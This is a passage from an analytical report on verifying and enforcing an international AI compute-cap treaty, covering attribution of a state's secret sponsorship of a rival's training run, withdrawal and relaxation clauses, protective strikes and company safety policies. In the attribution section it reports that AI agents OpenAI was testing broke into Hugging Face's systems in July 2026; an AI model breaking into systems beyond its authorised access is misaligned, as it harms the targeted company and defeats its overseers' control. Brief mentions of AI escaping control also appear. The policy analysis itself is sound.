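The trail is 12 times as common in sponsored projects as in unsponsored ones, but if B accused A whenever it found the trail, it would be wrong 43 per cent of the time. If A's private investors were active abroad, the trail would appear in more unsponsored projects and B would be wrong more often. If it appeared in 20 per cent of them, the chance of sponsorship when B found the trail would be only 25 per cent. With the original trail rates but an initial suspicion of 30 per cent, finding the trail would raise B's suspicion to about 84 per cent.

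More evidence helps if it is independent. Suppose B also learns that A's engineers are working on the project, which is five times as likely if A is the sponsor than if it is not. The probability that A is the sponsor then rises from 57 per cent to about 87 per cent. But if B learned about the engineers and the payments from the same informant, the second report should add much less. A spoiler or a third power that wants A and B to quarrel could also plant evidence pointing to A.

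Failing to find a trail would lower B's original estimate from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. A careful sponsor would leave fewer traces than the example assumes, so even this modest drop may be too large.

Confidence of 57 per cent about the payments is enough for B to ask A for an explanation and records, but it is weak support for sanctions. Even if B were certain about the payments, the training run might not legally count as A's act, because the courts also consider how much control A had over it.

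### Attributing an attack by AI agents

Attribution can be slow even when the responsible organisation has the records and is willing to publish them. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

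A government that had secretly sponsored such an attack would not publish its findings, so B would have to investigate using evidence from the victim's side. B would also have to determine whether anyone had ordered the attack. If it retaliated in the first week, it might punish a government for an attack that nobody in that government knew about.

C's long training run would give B more time, but B could easily spend most of it finding the site. Daley argues that monitors who detect a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied provide information but no warning. He wants monitoring during training, a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, so that B could request an enhanced inspection before it was sure of A's guilt.

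### Officials and firms that act without orders

A payment from A may also come from people whom A's central government does not control. Local officials often care more about investment and jobs than about enforcing national rules. In 2016 environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into air-quality monitors to improve the readings, and a court later jailed several people. Around that time, China's central government began sending its own inspection teams to the provinces because local reports were unreliable. Officials in a city that hopes to become an AI centre might similarly help a local company understate its training runs or hide a foreign subsidiary.

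Private employees can do the same in a country with strong courts. If the Super Micro allegations are true, a senior executive of an American company evaded American law for profit. WTOP News reports that the company says his alleged conduct broke its policies.

A would be legally responsible for what a city's officials did, but not automatically for what a private company did. B also has to consider what A's leaders wanted, since sanctions may be pointless against a government that was deceived.

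A's response to B's evidence can help B judge whether A's government ordered the scheme. A government that did not order it can freeze the payments, prosecute those responsible and hand over the records, while one that did risks exposing itself by taking these steps. Prosecutions are weaker evidence of innocence than records, because a guilty government can prosecute a few junior officials to protect itself. The parties could also let international inspectors contact companies and data centres directly, so that local officials do not control what the inspectors see.

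### How much monitoring is enough

Each of these checks shows B something A may have good reason to keep private. Daley argues that better monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Records of chip use might reveal how fast A can mobilise its computers, which sites do military work, or how a laboratory schedules its experiments. AI tools make it easier to draw such conclusions from harmless-looking data, and B can store the data until better tools arrive. A then restricts what it shares, B becomes less certain and asks for more, and A's fear of spying grows.

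Daley's historical example is the failure to agree on a complete nuclear test ban in 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. The MIRI draft's limit of 20 inspections a year could be bargained over in the same way.

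Dodge and Hochberg think an AI arms control treaty with China is hopeless. They claim that China favours arms control because it "intends to cheat" and because limits would slow the countries ahead of it. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. Instead, they want the United States to deny China chips, cloud access and expertise.

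Dodge and Hochberg present no direct evidence that China plans to cheat on an AI agreement. They infer it from China's conduct in trade and from the records of Germany and the Soviet Union. The risk is real, since the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 ban. But that ban had no inspections, which is a reason to insist on them in an AI agreement. Dodge and Hochberg also note that other governments knew of Germany's violations and lacked the will to act, a problem that better monitoring would not have solved.

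The smuggling cases support Dodge and Hochberg's argument less than they might seem to. Chinese buyers were evading controls that another country had imposed to hold China back, whereas a treaty would also have to offer China something it wanted, such as limits on American AI. The cases also show that stricter controls, their own alternative, would be hard to enforce. They describe the present controls as leaky, and stricter ones would need many of the same chip records and customer checks as a treaty.

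Their best argument is that the same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, so inspectors have no separate stock of weapons to count. Baker and colleagues would avoid part of this difficulty by checking which models, data and code ran on large clusters, whatever people later use them for. But much of the equipment they have in mind does not exist or has not been tested against a determined opponent. For now, a treaty would depend heavily on human sources and intelligence, and a government that already expects the other side to cheat may not think that is enough.

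Daley proposes slowing the spiral of suspicion by having monitoring systems separate evidence of compliance from other information, and by letting the inspected state check what the systems collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Daley also proposes joint tests of evasion methods, under assumptions agreed in advance, which would make it harder for opponents to treat every imaginable trick as proof that verification is impossible.

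Payments might be easier to check in this way than chips. A neutral auditor could ask A's state banks whether they had sent money to a named company in C, then tell B only "yes" or "no". A "yes" would be strong evidence, but a "no" would mean much less because an intelligence service would probably not pay from an account the auditor could see. In the 1920s, for example, the German navy hid its payments behind a bank it secretly controlled.

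## Response and withdrawal clauses for an AI agreement

Suppose States A and B agree to cap how dangerous an AI they can build. A right to exceed the cap or withdraw from the agreement would protect them if State C built a more dangerous AI than the cap allows, but it would also reward a party that helped C do so.

Finke would let parties withdraw fairly quickly in this situation. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would keep all parties bound by the cap but let them stop C's project, by force if necessary.

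Part of the disagreement is about what makes C dangerous. If the danger is that C's model could give C a military advantage, a better model might help A defend itself. But if the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, building a second one in A makes things worse. Scher (2025) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner along with everyone else. C's training run is only about as large as that of a model OpenAI released in 2025, so the danger looks more like the military kind.

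### Finke's conditions for loosening a limit

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a compute cap, and that some states with weaker AI industries have not. He uses the term "relaxation condition" for a condition that, once met, would raise the cap for every signatory, probably in several steps. None of the earlier treaties he surveyed states when its limits should end altogether. They mostly cover how a single state may leave.

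He judges possible conditions by whether they track the real level of risk even when people try to game them (accuracy), whether everyone can tell that they have come true, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether they have worked before. His ratings include these:

| Condition for loosening or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
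| Extraordinary events, judged by the departing state | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A shared global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and social preparation | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties failed to agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Any party could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

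The right to withdraw does badly on accuracy, the standard he considers most important. He includes it largely because a state that hasn't signed might realistically develop frontier AI, and says he would leave it out if no such state existed. By funding C, A could help bring about the event the clause is meant to address.

In his scenario, signatories can't switch off each other's chips and comply mainly to protect their reputations. These assumptions also suggest that A would benefit from a convincing threat from C, because A could then leave the agreement without looking like a cheat.

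The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. In Finke's example, the non-signatory already has its chips and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned one-gigawatt centre would take twelve. A signatory that gave notice when construction began could start training at about the same time as the non-signatory.

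This reasoning works less well for A and B, because their cap is so low. C needs only 1,000 chips, which by Scher's comparison use about as much electricity as 1,000 homes. A company could probably install them in an existing building within weeks. Finke acknowledges that four months could be too long if smaller data centres are quicker to build. His timing also depends on A noticing the chip purchase, but A might not learn of the project until C was well into its training run.

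The five-year limit gives A another opportunity. Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing, and that the renewal talks would attract lobbying. A could reveal C's project just before those talks and argue against an extension. If the agreement then lapsed, A would not need an exception, and no one would have to rule on its claim.

### Staging an incident, or a rival

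Finke considers allowing a higher cap only after a period without serious AI incidents. He warns that someone who wants the cap to stay in place could cause incidents on purpose. Such incidents would be hard to pick out, since a database he cites counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors.

The reverse trick, creating a danger so that the cap rises, is probably easier if the trigger is progress in a non-party. A saboteur has to keep causing harm for as long as the condition runs, and each incident is a crime that someone may solve, whereas a sponsor needs only one project, which may be legal in C. At the MIRI draft's 2025 chip price, a thousand chips would cost roughly $31 million. If the clause lets A judge the threat, the project only has to look alarming.

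Someone could also use a staged incident to argue for a higher cap. If C's model attacked A's banks, A could say it needed a stronger model to defend them, while a saboteur who preferred the cap would cite the same attack as proof that AI was too dangerous. A rule that automatically raised or lowered the cap after an attack would give someone a reason to arrange one.

Conditions based on safety research are harder for a sponsor to satisfy with money alone, but developers can meet them too early. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none got it to answer all ten test questions. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. B could at least repeat such a test itself, but it has no comparable test for whether A wanted C's project to exist.

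### Asking A to explain

Before anyone acts against C, B can use Article XI of the MIRI draft to question A. A party may raise "ambiguous situations" as well as suspected violations, so B could ask about A's links to the company in C before it had proof. A would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter period because AI changes so fast.

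If B isn't satisfied with the answer, it can take the matter to the Executive Council, which may ask the technical body for more documents. The Council can order extra monitoring, make a violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action.

These deadlines force A to respond quickly, but Article XI does not specify what a clarification must contain, so A could answer on the fifth day that it has no policy of supporting the company. The Council also has no deadline for its ruling. Scher and colleagues hope the process is fast enough that parties will wait for a ruling before using force, but a party that does not know how long the wait will be may use force first. As with inspections, a Council member could block a finding against itself, except in the version at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, where a majority decides.

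### Stopping C's project

Article XII allows "protective actions" against any state or other actor, including one that never joined, when there is credible evidence that it is trying, or will soon try, to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits. These can include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres, but must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, a party should first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

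Scher also points to stricter export controls and active work against smuggling rings. The draft gives non-parties an incentive to join, since members may keep using AI chips under supervision.

A sponsor that wants an excuse to build fares much worse under this arrangement than under an exception. A's own cap stays the same however alarming C becomes, and A may lose the project it paid for. The draft does more than any other proposal considered here to remove the reward for proxy provocation.

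But it gives a government that wants to attack C a new reason to secretly fund a project there and then cite that project as grounds for attack. Article XII forbids using protective action as a pretext for seizing territory, changing a regime or taking resources, and the party that acts must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. A government acting on a pretext could easily write such a statement, as Japan's officers at Mukden could have.

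A single party can act without the Executive Council's approval. The main check comes afterwards, when the Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed, but a party that sits on the Council can block an adverse finding against itself. The other parties promise not to retaliate against "measured" actions, so once C's data centre has been attacked, they are left to argue about whether the attack was measured.

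A strike could also destroy evidence. If A bombed the data centre it had financed, it would remove a threat and perhaps destroy the records of who paid for the centre. A could already have a copy of the model. At a minimum, the rule should require whoever stops a project to preserve its financial records, chips and logs for inspectors from both sides, though this would be difficult if they used a missile.

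A party could also make an honest mistake, because outsiders often can't tell whether a large building with a heavy power supply is training a new model or just running an old one for customers. The draft's presumption that unauthorised training is aimed at superintelligence makes inspectors' work easier, but it is dangerous as a basis for a strike. Applied to C, it would mean treating a run the size of one for a 2025 commercial model as an attempt to build something that could end humanity. The proportionality requirement ought to prevent a strike in that case, but the party planning the strike is the first to judge whether the requirement is met.

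The legal basis is weak as well. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but a training run is not an armed attack, and it usually isn't a sign that one is imminent. A and B can promise not to treat each other's strikes as aggression, but they can't waive C's rights. C could defend itself, and it might have a nuclear-armed ally.

Scher and colleagues cite actions against Iran's nuclear programme as precedents, including the Stuxnet computer attack, which destroyed centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025. That August, Scher said he did not think anyone yet knew how effective the strikes had been. Uranium enrichment requires large plants that take years to replace, whereas C's finished model would fit on a portable drive. Force therefore has to come before the training run ends, when evidence about the model is weakest.

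These are reasons to try milder forms of containment first, though those measures may not always work. The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea legally bind every UN member, but some members have violated them, and North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons.

### Leaving the MIRI draft

A party that finds Article XII inadequate may withdraw under a supreme-interests clause. It must give twelve months' notice and show during that year that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. To do this, it must transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. Other parties may still take protective action against it after it withdraws.

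Under these terms, A would gain nothing by manufacturing a threat to justify withdrawal, because it would leave with less computing power than it had as a party. Scher and colleagues say the terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They admit that withdrawal is hard to prevent in practice, citing North Korea.

An agreement could include stronger barriers to withdrawal if the parties want them. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Parties could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

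I would be surprised if either great power agreed to any of this while it feared that a non-party was catching up.

The terms are therefore more useful as a description of what a secure exit would require than as a text the two governments could sign soon.

### Company policies that depend on rivals

Two leading AI companies have faced a smaller version of this problem in their voluntary safety policies. Each company writes its own policy, judges its own compliance and can change the text when it likes.

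OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that applies if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements", but only after it confirms that the risks have changed, publicly announces the adjustment, and concludes that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

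In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. By August, the company was rewriting it after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Constantin (2026). It is unclear whether the clause about rivals will survive.

Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped that commitment. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the stricter measures alone, but it has made some commitments that apply when it is confident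 that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It concedes that this has not yet happened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, mentions a second reason for changing the old policy, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had become dangerous because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

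Supporters and critics disagree about how much changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the new version, points out that earlier versions already said Anthropic might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. A commenter on another copy of the post replies that the old text read as an unconditional promise, and that making it depend on others is a massive change.

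A company could exploit a clause like OpenAI's by quietly helping a small firm release an unsafe model, though nothing suggests that OpenAI or anyone else has done so. A company would gain less from this tactic under Anthropic's conditional commitments, because the stricter measures do not bind until others join. But a single holdout can keep those measures from ever taking effect, much as Japan's refusal in 1937 raised the limit on battleship guns for everyone.

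A treaty could borrow OpenAI's requirement of public confirmation and its rule that the response must stay more cautious than the conduct that prompted it. Neither would stop a party from helping a rival and then using the rival's conduct to justify its own response, because OpenAI's published conditions do not require checking who helped the rival.

### A narrower exception

If A and B insist on an exception to their cap, they could limit it in several ways. Some come from published proposals, and the rest are inferences from older treaties and law. No government has agreed to any of them for AI.

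| Safeguard | What it would require | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Containment first | A and B cut off chips, cloud services and money, and offer C terms for joining | Scher and colleagues, who propose containment instead of an exception |
| Joint certification | A panel confirms that the project exists, exceeds the cap and endangers the parties | Inference from Egypt's need for Israel's consent in Sinai |
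| Equal increases | A and B get the same higher cap on the same day, no higher than C's run | Finke for raising the cap for everyone; the ceiling is an inference |
| A time limit | The higher cap lapses unless the parties renew it | Inference from the 30-day limit on urgent changes in the MIRI draft |
| Disclosure | Both governments declare their links to the project | Inference |
| No benefit for a sponsor | A party that materially helped the project can't use the exception | Inference from the legal bar on pleading a necessity one helped to create |
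| Review and repayment | The panel reopens the case if new evidence appears, and a sponsor gives up what it gained | Scher and colleagues for later review of protective actions; repayment is an inference |

Equal increases reduce A's reward for the sponsorship even when B never discovers it. In the payoff calculation, the scheme stopped being worthwhile once A lost more from B's matching build-up than it gained. The drawback is that equal increases leave two governments with dangerous models because a third started building one.

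Disclosure has to cover B as well as A, since B might be C's sponsor. It should include government money, government-controlled companies, seconded staff and any private investment the government knows about. A small private stake alone should not disqualify a party. The panel would ask whether the government knew about the help and whether the project would have gone ahead without it.

Repayment is the least reliable of these safeguards. A could delete its model in front of inspectors and keep a copy. Giving B a copy would restore the balance, but it would also give another country the dangerous model. A security deposit might work better. Each party could place some of its chips under joint control before training above the cap, and would lose them if the panel later found that it had sponsored the threat.

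Suppose again that A learns of C's project on day 60 of the 145-day run and gives notice that day. Suppose too that A has 5,000 chips, so a run as large as C's would take it about 29 days. The timing under three sets of rules would be:

| Rule | A may start training | A finishes |
|---|---|---|
| A panel that rules within 30 days | Day 90 | Day 119 |
| Finke's withdrawal clause, four months | About day 180 | About day 209 |
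| MIRI draft's withdrawal clause, twelve months | Not after surrendering its clusters | Never |

### If A is guilty

Suppose A's intelligence service paid for the project in C. When A gives notice, it must declare its links to the project. If it tells the truth, it loses the exception, and it can reduce the danger itself by ending the payments.

If A lies, the false declaration is a breach even if the payments were not. The MIRI draft protects people who report the "falsification of declarations", so an accountant at A's investment fund would no longer have to wonder whether the payments themselves were a violation.

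A must then help cut off C's supplies. If A does so sincerely, the project may collapse and A will have wasted its money. If A secretly replaces the chips and funds that C has lost, it creates new transactions for B to find.

A careful sponsor might still get around these clauses. Both parties could start training on day 90, but A might have spent months preparing while B had only 30 days. If B needed until day 200 to finish, A would lead by 81 days. The parties could delay the start until both were ready, but B could then hold up the response by preparing slowly.

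A might also claim that its secret copy of C's model came from its own lawful training run. Inspectors could catch this by monitoring the run and keeping copies of the model from different stages.

If proof of the payments arrived on day 300, B could take A's deposit but could not undo what A had learned from the model or done with it by then.

### If A is innocent

Now suppose C's government paid for the project and A had no part in it. A declares that a pension fund on its territory owns 2 per cent of the company. B asks for more records, perhaps out of suspicion or to gain time. Under the rule above, the panel could accept the declaration and move on, because A's government did not direct the investment and the project did not depend on it.

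The best outcome for A is that C accepts supervision in return for keeping its chips. C's run stops, nobody exceeds the cap, and A loses little except some privacy. If A were guilty, this outcome would disappoint it, so B could learn something from how hard each government worked to achieve it.

If C refuses, A can finish before C only because A has more chips. With 1,000 chips, A would finish on day 235, three months after C. If C had 5,000 chips and began its run on day 0, it would finish on about day 29, before A notices the project in this example.

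The case is harder if private investors in A supplied most of the money without their government's knowledge. Barring A from the exception would punish it for carelessness while leaving it exposed to a real danger. The parties could instead jointly train one defensive model at a monitored site, with equal access for both. Finke discusses a shared global project as a condition for relaxing limits, and warns that any state whose participation is essential gains power over the others, which would also be true here.

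### Sovereignty, delay and vetoes

Few governments will let a panel decide whether they are in danger. Finke thinks that a state is more likely to break an agreement if it has no plausible way to leave, so the parties would probably have to keep a right of withdrawal. But if withdrawal were easy, A could use it to avoid the panel. Getting an exception should therefore take less time than withdrawing, so that governments have a reason to submit their evidence. Thirty days for an exception and twelve months for withdrawal would give them that reason, but a four-month withdrawal period might not if A had already used the time to prepare.

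Disclosure raises a sovereignty problem, because even an innocent A would have to show a rival some of its foreign investments, which might include legitimate secrets of its intelligence service. A neutral auditor, like the one suggested for bank payments, could limit what the rival sees.

The objection from delay is strongest when a small lead matters a lot. A partial answer is to let both parties prepare while the panel works. They could buy chips, install them and test the power supply under inspection, but not begin the training run. Preparation is easier to reverse than training, and it can take longer. Allowing it would also help A if A were guilty, but B could prepare at the same time.

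Vetoes are harder to avoid in an agreement between two parties. If B can veto an exception for A, then A depends on its rival even when A is innocent. If neither party has a veto, A can get an exception just by announcing it. A panel with members from other countries removes the formal veto, but A and B would still argue over who sits on it, and each could threaten to leave the agreement if it lost.

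The parties also need a rule for what happens if the panel can't decide by its deadline. Automatic permission would encourage A to submit confusing evidence, while automatic refusal would encourage B to withhold evidence. Letting preparations continue but keeping the ban on training would make stalling less useful to both, although an innocent A would bear most of the risk if C finished first.
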